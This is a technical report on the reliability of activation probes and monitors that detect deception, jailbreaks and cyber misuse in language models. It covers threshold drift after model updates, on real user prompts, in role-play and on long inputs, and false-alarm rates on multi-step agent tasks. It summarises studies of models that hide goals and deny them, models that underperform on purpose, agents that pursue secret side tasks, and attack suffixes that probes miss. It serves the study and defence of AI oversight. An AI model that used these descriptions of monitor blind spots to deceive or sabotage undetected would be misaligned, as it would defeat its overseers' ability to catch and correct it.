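The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some misaligned models. The proof assumes that the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour look random to anyone without a secret key. A question about weight doesn't look random, so the theorem doesn't explain the experiment. The proof also treats the model's internal computation as a black box, but a probe reads that computation. Haralambiev only conjectures that the result extends to this case.

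Still, the distinction matters for diagnosing what went wrong after an update. The Fanatic's hostile replies look less deceptive to the probe than honest replies do, so the problem is not threshold drift, which moving the threshold would fix. If the Fanatic knows it is doing harm and the probe fails to detect this, the problem is ranking loss, and a probe trained on confirmed deception by the same model might recover the signal. If the Fanatic sincerely believes that it is helping, it isn't deceiving anyone. In that case the probe is correct not to flag it, the probe's recall has not changed, and the operator needs a detector for harmful conduct instead.

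Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model organism is a cleaner case. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denies doing so. For free users, it behaves like the original model. At a 2% FPR, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users does not believe it has the goal. The 2% alarm rate matches the rate expected from honest denials, but the AUROC for free users was 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the probe's scores for those denials still differed somewhat from its scores for honest ones.

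The maths underperformer may be similar. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, these models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, yet Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe barely reacted when the model denied the habit in conversation (AUROC 0.63). AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. The model may represent the habit internally only when something brings it up, in which case its other denials might not be lies. This explanation needs independent support, because if a low probe score counted as proof that the model isn't lying, no probe could ever miss a lie.

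### What counts as a missed lie

Independent support is hard to get, which is Smith and colleagues' central objection. To call a reply strategic deception, a researcher must know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. An opossum playing dead creates a false belief by reflex, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and a model's behaviour often fits both descriptions. Prompts can also change a model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it held to that identity so firmly that they thought its claim was better described as sincere.

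Fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem. Training a model on lies may teach it only a reflex. Training it on invented documents can give it a known false belief, but this doesn't always work, and checking whether it did requires the same methods as for any other model. Labels taken from the model's written reasoning mark a deceptive response as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention the deception. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their own reliance on such reasoning favours detectors that read it.

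*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports that probes separated models trained on wrong answers from models trained on right ones almost perfectly, even though there was no evidence that the first group knew the right answers. A probe could also detect LoRA training itself with an AUC of 0.99 or more, whatever the training data contained. A probe that appears to detect lies by comparing a fine-tuned liar with its base model may therefore be detecting the fine-tuning.

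Doubtful labels are common. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of theirs after a second check. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the answer key for one Liars' Bench setting, where models answer questions on dangerous topics. The check contradicted the key for 34% of Llama 3.3 70B's supposed lies and 13% of its supposedly honest answers. The check may sometimes be wrong, but errors on this scale would obscure most drift. If 34% of supposed lies were really honest mistakes that score like honest replies, a probe with a true recall of 75% would appear to have about 50%.

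Labeling errors among the honest examples can do even more damage when those examples are used to set the threshold. Suppose 5% of an "honest" calibration set are undetected lies. In the worked example, setting the threshold so that only 1% of that set exceeds it would reduce recall from 75% to 20%. Ordinary chat is therefore a safer source of calibration text, though it has other faults.

An operator who compares recall before and after an update therefore has two unknowns. Running the same stored lies through both versions keeps the wording fixed, but the labels may no longer be correct, because a fine-tuned model can believe what its predecessor only pretended to believe. The operator has to check the new model's beliefs again on unfamiliar tasks, as Cooney and colleagues did with the French translations, and drop the cases where the belief has changed. Otherwise the measured recall can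 fall even if the probe works as well as before.

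## Calibration prompts compared with real user traffic

A deception probe's threshold can also become unsuitable while the model stays the same, because real users' prompts differ from those in instruction datasets. The standard method sets the threshold on replies to Alpaca prompts, which are short, clean and self-contained. Real users paste in long passages from web pages, switch languages, leave sentences unfinished and ask the model to play a villain. If benign replies to such prompts tend to score higher than the Alpaca replies, the threshold is too low for them and the realized false positive rate is above the nominal one.

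Tidy text is likely to score lower than real user prompts for two reasons. A probe's benign training examples usually come from instruction datasets too, so training has already pushed down the scores of text like the calibration set. Tidy datasets also contain few oddities, and the threshold depends on the oddest few percent of benign cases. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a tidy dataset. A 5% FPR then requires a threshold of 1.645, but if benign prompts from real users have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2, 17% of them will raise an alarm.

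### Jailbreak detectors on real prompts

The most direct measurement concerns jailbreaks, not deception. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested four detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The detector most like a deception probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations, trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, layer by layer. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change if it trained on the prompt, and HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. As a baseline unrelated to harm, the researchers also measured perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability.

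The researchers set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real user prompts. The table gives the results for the linear probe. Detection is the average recall over twelve jailbreak families. The last two columns show the results after the threshold was reset on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts.

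| Model | FPR on ToxicChat | FPR on WildChat | Detection | FPR on ToxicChat after resetting | Detection after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95% | 4.0% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88% | 3.0% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 77% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 77% | about 5% | 40% |

The other detectors drifted as well. On ToxicChat, MTK's FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, and GradSafe's from 7.8% to 30.4%. HiddenDetect drifted least, with an FPR of 2.6% to 9.8%, but it caught very few jailbreaks on two of the models. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%.

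With only 200 calibration prompts, some of this could be due to chance. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 200 scores, the true FPR is above about 7.7% one time in twenty, even when the traffic hasn't changed. Measuring the rate on only 500 prompts adds noise, so Tehabsim and colleagues treat anything up to about 9% as compatible with chance. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations were above that limit, including all four linear probes.

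The researchers also tested the effect of sample size, though only for MTK. When they set its threshold on subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set, the FPR stayed lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered, not just the number. Thresholds also carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly.

Overlap with the training data explains part of the gap. Dolly supplied 300 of the linear probe's 800 benign training prompts, and the calibration prompts, though different, also came from Dolly. But overlap can't explain all of it, because the perplexity baseline has no training prompts and still had an FPR of 12% to 17% on ToxicChat. Real prompts are also less predictable than the calibration prompts. Some of the "benign" real prompts may also have been unlabelled attacks. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs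 of a jailbreak changed little, but subtler attacks could remain, since WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically.

### What resetting the threshold costs

Resetting the threshold on real prompts fixed the false alarms, but the linear probe then missed many more jailbreaks. Its earlier detection rates of 77% to 95% came with an FPR of 12% to 20% on real traffic, so the probe had never been able to catch that many attacks while keeping the FPR within 5%.

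In the numerical example above, suppose attack scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The old threshold catches 91% of attacks. Restoring a 5% FPR on real prompts requires raising the threshold to 2.474, which catches only 70%. AUROC is 0.983 when the benign cases come from the tidy dataset and 0.945 when they come from real users. This is ranking loss rather than an offset, because the benign scores moved towards the attack scores while the attack scores stayed the same. Unlike the ranking loss that follows a model update, it occurs even though the probe reads the same attacks as well as before, because the benign text is harder to distinguish from them.

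At a 1% budget, the linear probes caught between 19% and 42% of jailbreaks on average, and no other internal detector exceeded 42% on any model. Some attacks were much harder to detect than these averages suggest. The family the paper calls SAA appends a string of odd characters to a harmful request, and at the 5% setting the linear probe caught almost none of these attacks on three of the four models. On Llama 3, the probe ranked them poorly (AUROC 0.586), so no threshold would have helped much.

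MTK failed on the same attacks in a different way. On Llama 2 its AUROC for them was 0.942, but it caught only 11% of them at a realized FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Nearly all the attack scores must have been just below the first threshold, where a small drift can make the alarm miss most of these attacks or catch all of them.

Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector's reference data can help it catch that attack, but may make it worse at catching others. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones and reset the threshold, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change made SAA detection worse and cut the average for the other families from 47% to 10%.

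It is unclear how well these numbers apply to deception probes. The jailbreak detectors read users' prompts, while a deception probe usually reads replies. The same model generates all the replies, so they may vary less than prompts do. But a reply's activations also carry information about the whole conversation before it. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment by setting a deception probe's threshold on instruction data and counting its false alarms on real conversations. Existing tests of deception probes mostly measure ranking.

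### Pirates, poets and sarcasm

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how changing only the style of the text affects the probes. Kumar instructed four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, to answer factual questions honestly or to lie, and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the reply. On plain text, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every size. Kumar then tested the probes on eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic.

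| Probe and test text | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain text, tested on eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Trained on plain text and four styles, tested on those styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Trained on plain text and four styles, tested on the other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The larger model's probe fell to chance. If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, even the smaller model's AUROC of 0.759 would mean a recall of only 9% at a 1% FPR. A new threshold can't fix this, because the probes have become worse at ranking deceptive replies above honest ones. The scores may also have shifted overall, which AUROC doesn't measure. Honest pirate-style replies could raise far too many false alarms even with the retrained probes.

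The recovery after retraining is encouraging because the four test styles were new to the probe. Evidently, the signal was still in the activations, and the first probes had relied on features that worked only in plain text. Kumar found that information about deception is spread thinly over several directions. Probes limited to one dimension had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80, while those using five had AUROCs above 0.90. With several directions available, training on a single style does not favor the features that carry over to other styles.

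The test's weakness is that the label comes from the instruction. Kumar estimates that 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" replies may not have been deceptive, since the models sometimes answered correctly after being told to lie. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction rather than deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, provides direct evidence of this problem. Its probes could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions when the reply contained no claim and so couldn't have been a lie.

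### From one kind of deception to another

Changing the situation can hurt a probe's performance more than changing the style. A test on five small models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemma 2 9B, used the role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging datasets from the founding study. Each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other two. All five models read the same replies, written by Llama 3.3 70B.

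The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging did worst, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, so honest answers usually scored higher for deception than deliberate failures did. Reversing the sign of those probes would have given 0.73 to 0.84, but an operator would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know the sign was wrong.

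Surface features probably account for part of this. The role-playing replies are free conversation, while the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on sandbagging reached 0.99 or more on their own dataset even with the 1B model, which seems too high for a subtle form of deception. Knowing only which question bank a question came from gave an AUC of 0.946. The results are also weak evidence about larger models that read their own lies.

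EleutherAI found the same pattern when it ran five linear probes on a wide collection of deception datasets after the 2026 lie-detection contest. Each probe did very well on some datasets, and each ranked honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones on at least one. Yoo and Skapars suggest that probes put most of their weight on directions that encode surface features of the training set. They had a language model inspect the texts that most and least activated each direction, and kept only the directions that seemed to concern deception in general. On insider-trading reports, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best possible choice of directions, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%.

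All of these failures are ranking loss, and false alarms on ordinary chat would give an operator no hint of them.

### Fiction, role-play and honest talk about lying

Alpaca is an especially poor guide to benign text that resembles deception, because its everyday instructions include little of it. Real users ask for stories with lying characters, play social-deduction games, discuss scams and propaganda, and ask why a common belief is wrong. Companies give their chatbots personas and tell them to keep some things confidential. A deception probe will probably react more to this text than to a recipe.

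Published tests seldom report a false-alarm rate for fiction. Natarajan and colleagues saw alarms on fiction but give no figure for them. They describe one case in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard instruction-pair probe scored the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a second probe, trained with instructions about telling outright lies, scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

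An older honesty detector for Mistral 7B, built from similar pairs of instructions, reacted to lies but also to short stories, correct computer code and correct arithmetic. It scored a sum about ten dollars as honest, but scored the same sum about ten "qubiots", an invented currency, as much less honest. It also reacted when the model accurately described a popular misconception. Adding fiction to the honest training examples stopped the alarms on fiction but not those on code and reasoning, so each kind of benign text may need its own examples.

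The role-play test by von Klinski and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. They first compared the false answers of 15 characters with true answers that the models gave as ordinary assistants. They then compared true and false answers that followed the same character description. The false answers and their context were the same in both comparisons, so any fall in AUROC in the second must come from true answers scoring higher when they follow a character description.

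The last column below shows the FPR implied by that rise, assuming bell curves of equal spread and a threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the assistant's true answers. The AUROCs are for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over characters.

| Probe | AUROC, true answers from the assistant | AUROC, true answers after a character description | Estimated FPR after a character description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 55% |
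| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 29% |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 8% |
| Paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.1% |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.3% |

These estimates are crude. A model playing a flat-earther would rarely give the true answer unprompted, but one playing a spokesperson or a sales assistant often would. Under the same assumptions, the instruction-pair probe would flag 22% of the false answers, so true answers given in character would raise alarms more often than false ones. A separate threshold for role-play might help the probe trained on role-play scenarios, because it still mostly ranks false answers above true ones.

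The training data seems to explain the difference. The fourth probe learned from true and false replies to identical prompts, so it couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart. But it did badly on a different test. Von Klinski and colleagues asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The fourth probe's AUROC was 0.032, and the instruction-pair probe's was 0.170, so both usually scored the correct answer in the wrong brackets as more deceptive. Ordinary traffic contains plenty of honest replies that get the format wrong. The researchers' own probe had a perfect AUROC on this test, as expected, because its training data included true answers that broke an instruction.

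Honest talk about lying can go into the training data in the same way. In many of the transcripts Hollinsworth and colleagues collected, the model gives a true or false answer and then says whether that answer was accurate. A false answer followed by an admission counts as honest, so a probe can't succeed by reacting to every conversation that contains a lie.

Some of these cases have no agreed label. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther's false answer as a lie, because the user reads the same false statement whatever the model's reason for making it. EleutherAI objects to labels of this kind. In one reply from a public benchmark, the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer as requested, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The benchmark labels this a lie, though it misleads nobody. An alarm on that reply adds to recall if the reply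 counts as a lie and to the FPR if it doesn't, so an operator has to choose a definition before measuring either.

Even a small share of role-play can cause most of the false alarms. Suppose 5% of a service's honest replies are in character, with the 29% FPR estimated for the instruction-pair probe, and the rest have an FPR of 1%. The overall FPR is then 2.4%, and 60% of the false alarms come from role-play. Raising one threshold for all traffic to bring the overall FPR back to 1% would reduce recall from 75% to 58% in the report's worked example, and the probe would also miss more lies told in ordinary conversations.

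## Long inputs

A threshold calibrated on short text can fail on a long input even when none of the input's tokens looks unusual, because the score combines more tokens. If the score is a mean, the alarm tends to miss what it is meant to detect. If the score is a maximum, the alarm tends to go off on benign text.

### How length changes a score

Suppose a lie raises the values of twenty tokens by 5 each. This lifts the mean by 0.5 in a 200-token text but by only 0.005 in a 20,000-token text.

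Suppose that benign token values are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The means of 200-token benign texts then have a standard deviation of 0.071, so a 1% FPR needs a threshold of 0.16, which a 200-token text containing the lie easily exceeds. A 20,000-token text containing the same lie has almost no chance of reaching 0.16. A separate threshold for long texts would barely help, because the means of benign texts that long have a standard deviation of 0.007, and the lie moves the score by only 0.7 standard deviations. Because of this ranking loss, the probe would catch only about 5% of such lies at a 1% FPR. The real catch rate is probably even lower, because real benign texts also differ in subject and style, and averaging over more tokens doesn't remove those differences.

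False alarms become rarer too, because means over more tokens vary less. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive a formula for this effect in detectors of AI-written text. If the average token value doesn't depend on length, a threshold with a 1% FPR at length n₀ has, at length n,

FPR = 1 − Φ(2.326 · √(n/n₀))

Doubling the length cuts the false positive rate to 0.05%, and quartering it raises the rate to 12%. An operator who calibrates on long replies should therefore expect too many false alarms on short ones.

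Predicting whether a probe's FPR will rise or fall on shorter or longer inputs requires measuring how its average token value changes with length. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for AI-text detectors at a 5% FPR on 200-token passages, then applied them to 10-token passages written by people. Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two models, has nearly the same average at every length, and it flagged 29% of the short passages. A detector based on the average log-probability of each token flagged only 1%, because that average falls sharply on short passages.

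When a text's score is the maximum over its tokens, the FPR rises with length. Suppose a benign 1,000-token text has a 99% chance of staying below the threshold. If tokens are independent, a benign 100,000-token text has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of staying below it, so the FPR is 63%. Real tokens are correlated because neighbouring tokens share a context and a subject, so this calculation shows the direction of the drift but not its size.

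Single words can cause many of the false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), a study of probes for harmful intent, describes benign exchanges that most of its probes flagged because the probes gave too much weight to a few technical terms. A long document is more likely to contain such a term, and one is enough to trigger an alarm if the document's score is the maximum of its token scores.

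A new threshold can repair much more of this damage when a text's score is its maximum token value than when it is the mean. If benign token values are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, a 1% FPR needs a threshold on the maximum of 4.26 for 1,000 tokens and 5.20 for 100,000. A text with twenty tokens whose values average 5 will almost certainly have at least one above 5.20. Longer inputs therefore raise the maximum scores of benign texts without hiding the signal, as they do when scores are averaged.

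### Gemini's cyber-misuse probes

The best evidence on long inputs comes from Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

The researchers trained most of the probes only on short text, mainly 1,928 attack prompts of under 10,000 tokens each and 1,206 ordinary benign prompts. For the long benign test, they took coding requests from the short benign test set, had Gemini recall related GitHub repositories, and put that code before or after the request. The resulting prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

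Instead of fixing an FPR, the researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation prompts:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The rule gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary benign prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The validation prompts were short and included only ordinary benign requests and attacks, so the rule accepted one more percentage point of false alarms only if it avoided more than ten points of missed attacks. In the report's worked example, the rule would set the threshold at 2.27, with an FPR of 1.2% and a recall of 77%. Unlike setting the threshold at a percentile of benign scores, this rule requires labelled attacks.

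The probes differ mainly in how they combine tokens. The simplest multiplies each token's activations by one list of weights and averages the results over the prompt. A variant computes a running value at each token by averaging that token's own value with the previous running value, then uses the highest running value in the prompt as the score. The latest five tokens carry 97% of the weight in each running value, so this rule is close to taking a maximum.

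The other designs first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which produces a new list of numbers y. An attention probe then has several heads, each with two learned lists of weights, q and v. A head gives token j the value v·yⱼ and the importance exp(q·yⱼ), and its output is the average value weighted by importance:

head output = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

The score is the sum over heads. A head can learn to concentrate on suspicious tokens, but their share of the total importance still depends on every other token in the prompt. If twenty attack tokens each have 148 times the importance of an ordinary token (q·y higher by 5), they hold 75% of the total importance in a 1,000-token prompt and 0.3% in a 900,000-token one.

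MultiMax, one of the paper's new designs, drops the importance weights. Each head finds the highest value of v·yⱼ in the prompt, and the score is the sum of these maxima, so surrounding text cannot dilute them.

The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further work, slides a ten-token window along the prompt. It computes an importance-weighted average inside each window, as an attention probe would, and uses the highest average as the score. Tokens outside the window can't dilute a short harmful passage. A single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum, unless the probe gives that token most of the importance in its window.

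| Probe | False alarms, short benign | False alarms, long benign | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest running value | 1.0% | 13.5% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention in training, maxima in use | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
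| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Rolling window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long text too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The averaging and maximum-based probes failed in opposite directions, as expected from the arithmetic. The linear mean probe missed nearly every long attack, and its false alarms fell by half. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but flagged four out of five benign long prompts. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and raised no false alarms on long benign prompts, although they describe its weakness as overtriggering on long contexts.

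The rolling-window probe's small rise in false alarms could be chance. Its 1.2% false-alarm rate on the 812 long benign prompts is 10 false alarms, and the short-text rate would have given about 6. The paper gives conflicting counts for the long attacks, but nearly all of its percentages fit a set of 231, in which case the 3.0% miss rate would be 7 missed attacks.

The exact figures are also uncertain for other reasons. Most of each long prompt is source code, so the long prompts differ from the short ones in content as well as length, and the code may have caused some of the false alarms. The test also jumps from short prompts to nearly a million tokens, so it doesn't show at what length the drift begins. Results for the MultiMax designs varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers kept the run that did best out of 100 on short validation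 prompts. That run may have done poorly on long ones, so another selection might not give 82%. They also chose the rolling-window probe after comparing test results that included the long prompts, which makes its figures somewhat too favorable.

Long inputs can also make monitors that read the text miss more attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted to classify the same requests, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones.

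### Changing the aggregation or the training data

A better aggregation rule is the remedy that takes the fewest resources, because it needs no long training text and adds almost no compute when the probe runs. It also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on short text. Kramár and colleagues tried the same designs on public classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, using similar training and test texts. The attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the rolling-window probe 0.979. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and the task closest to deception, the figures were 0.94 and 0.93.

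Maximum and window-average scoring did less well in earlier tests of simpler probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the maximum and the highest 40-token window average nearly matched the mean on one data set but were less consistent overall. An operator who compares rules only on short text might therefore choose the mean, which did worst on long attacks in the Gemini study.

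Kramár and colleagues also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. After about 2,500 attempts, its best design combined the highest and lowest value of each learned feature across the prompt. On long text, it had a 1.7% FPR and missed 4.8% of attacks. The probe trained on short text, but the search used some long-text errors to score candidates, so this is weaker evidence that a design can work on long text without using long-text data.

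Training on long text also worked, even for the attention design that had missed 88% of long attacks. That design was therefore capable of detecting such attacks but had not learned to. But training on long text cost 22 times as much. For a model with 4,096 activation entries per token, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take about 8 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. The full training set didn't fit in the memory of the researchers' processors, so they had to keep moving data in and out. The added cost is high for an operator who must retrain the probe after every model update, though a team that trains one probe a year might accept it.

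### A threshold for each length band

The operator can also keep the same probe and set a separate threshold for each range of input lengths. This should help maximum-based probes most, and a second set of results from Kramár and colleagues supports that. They repeated the selection with missed attacks weighted at 1 instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds. For the attention probe scored by maxima, false alarms on long text fell from 44% to 3.8%, while missed long attacks rose only from 0% to 2.2%. For the 20-head MultiMax probe, false alarms fell from 82% to 23% and missed attacks rose to 0.9%. The new weights may also have selected different training runs, so the higher thresholds may not explain all of the improvement. Still, these probes evidently ranked most long attacks above most long benign prompts, and much of the problem was that the thresholds were too low for long text.

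Lowering the threshold for long prompts is less promising for the linear mean probe. It would catch some more attacks, but if the signal has shrunk as much as the dilution example suggests, false alarms would rise almost as fast. The attention probe is harder to judge because the paper doesn't report how well it ranked the long prompts, but it had no false alarms on long text, which leaves room for a lower threshold.

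Janga and Zhan tested separate thresholds for each input length on their text detectors. With a target FPR of 5%, the average over 300 random splits of the data was between 4.93% and 5.02% for all three detectors at all six lengths from 10 to 200 tokens. Wide bands worked much less well. When one Binoculars threshold covered everything from 10 to 100 tokens, the FPR was 10.6% at the short end and 1.4% at the long end. For a probe that takes a maximum over independent tokens, a low FPR is roughly proportional to length, so it would vary about tenfold across a band from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

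Even with correct false-alarm rates, the detectors were not useful on short text. With its own threshold, Binoculars caught 59% of AI-written passages at 200 tokens and 11% at 10. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule that withholds a verdict in any length band where recall is too low. In a safety monitor, users could exploit this rule by padding a prompt to a length that gets no verdict, so the operator would have to send those inputs to another monitor. The rule also needs labelled positive examples in every band, and these are scarce for deception.

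Length bands don't remove other differences between kinds of text. At 50 tokens, a log-probability threshold with the right average false positive rate flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages.

Each band needs its own calibration set. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of a detector for AI-generated ideas in long-form writing, sets a threshold for a group of documents only if the calibration set should produce at least 25 false positives. At a 1% FPR, that means 2,500 benign documents per band. If documents in the longest band average 900,000 tokens, the model has to process 2.25 billion tokens to calibrate that band. The 299-case minimum from the Neyman–Pearson rule would reduce this to about 270 million, but the threshold would be less reliable. Calibration avoids the memory problem of training on long text because the operator has to store only one score per document, but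 the operator has to repeat the work whenever the model changes.

### Deception probes on long text

No published study appears to have set a deception probe's threshold on short replies and then measured its FPR and recall on long ones. The results on cyber misuse carry over only partly, because those probes read the whole prompt while deception probes usually read the reply. If a user pastes in a 500-page contract and gets a two-sentence answer, a probe that reads the reply averages over only those two sentences. The contract can still change the score by affecting the reply's activations, but its own tokens don't dilute the average.

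Long replies are a clearer danger, because the standard instruction-pair probe averages over the whole reply. If a tenth of a long reply is deceptive and the rest scores like honest text, the average score of deceptive replies in the worked example falls from 3 to 0.3. If the spread of scores stays the same, recall falls from 75% to about 2%.

The closest evidence comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who tested their falsehood probes on long transcripts of AI agents secretly pursuing a task the user hadn't asked for. After each step, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and the probe read only the question and its short answer. The probe therefore reads nearly the same number of tokens however long the transcript grows, which avoids both dilution and the tendency of a maximum score to rise with length. On SHADE-Arena, one of their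 two sets of agent tasks, their best probe on the largest Qwen 3.5 model flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the hidden task onwards, at a 1% FPR.

This doesn't show that a threshold still works when transcript length changes, because the researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure recall and don't appear to report error rates by length. Length also still seems to matter. On BashArena, the other set of tasks, the long episodes produced false positives with the general question, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. That raised the AUROC of nearly every probe, by up to 0.12. A fixed reading window limits how many tokens enter the score, but the activations in that window still depend on the whole transcript.

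*AgentDecept* uses a rule that is more sensitive to length. Its probes take the highest value among all the tokens an agent wrote in a run, and runs average 16 turns. The benchmark doesn't appear to separate results by run length. If the probes behaved like MultiMax, honest runs with more text would score higher. Each new step also gives the alarm another chance to go off.

The construction from the Gemini study would also work for a deception probe. An operator could place long documents before stored honest conversations, or have the model write honest reports of increasing length, and count the alarms at the old threshold. This test needs no examples of deception, but it would measure only false alarms. Measuring recall would require confirmed lies within long replies that are otherwise honest.

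## Agents and repeated chances for a false alarm

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a probe can raise an alarm at any of them. If an alarm stops the agent or calls in a reviewer, a single false alarm interrupts the task. The operator therefore cares about the share of honest tasks with at least one alarm.

### From a step to a task

Suppose every step of an honest task has probability p of raising an alarm, independently of the other steps. The task stays free of alarms only if all n steps do, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

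task-level FPR = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Steps in the task | Task-level FPR at 1% per step | Task-level FPR at 5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% |

Steps of the same task share instructions and a growing transcript, so they are seldom independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives limits that hold however the steps are related:

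p ≤ task-level FPR ≤ min(1, np)

The task-level rate is lowest when a few tasks raise a false alarm at every step and the rest raise none. It is highest when no task has more than one false alarm. For 50 steps at 1% each, the limits are 1% and 50%. Measuring the step-level FPR more precisely doesn't narrow this range, because the step-level FPR doesn't depend on how the alarms are spread over tasks.

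In the worked example, 39.5% of honest fifty-step tasks raise an alarm if the steps' scores are independent. The share falls to about 17% if half of the variance in honest scores comes from differences between tasks that affect every step of a task equally.

Some published figures allow a check against real agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues labeled their test data by having Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic language model, check every step of three agents' work for four kinds of sabotage. Some of the runs were honest, so any sabotage it reported in them was a false alarm. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* scores conversations in chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. That paper's figures imply about 13 chunks per benign conversation.

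| Monitor | Checks per honest run | False alarms per check | Runs flagged if checks were independent | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 on Qwen3.5-397B | 311 | 0.13% | 33% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 on Nemotron-3 Ultra | 406 | 0.05% | 20% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 on Kimi K3 | 197 | 0.07% | 12% | 7% |
| Cyber-misuse probe | about 13 | 0.80% | 10% | 5.4% |

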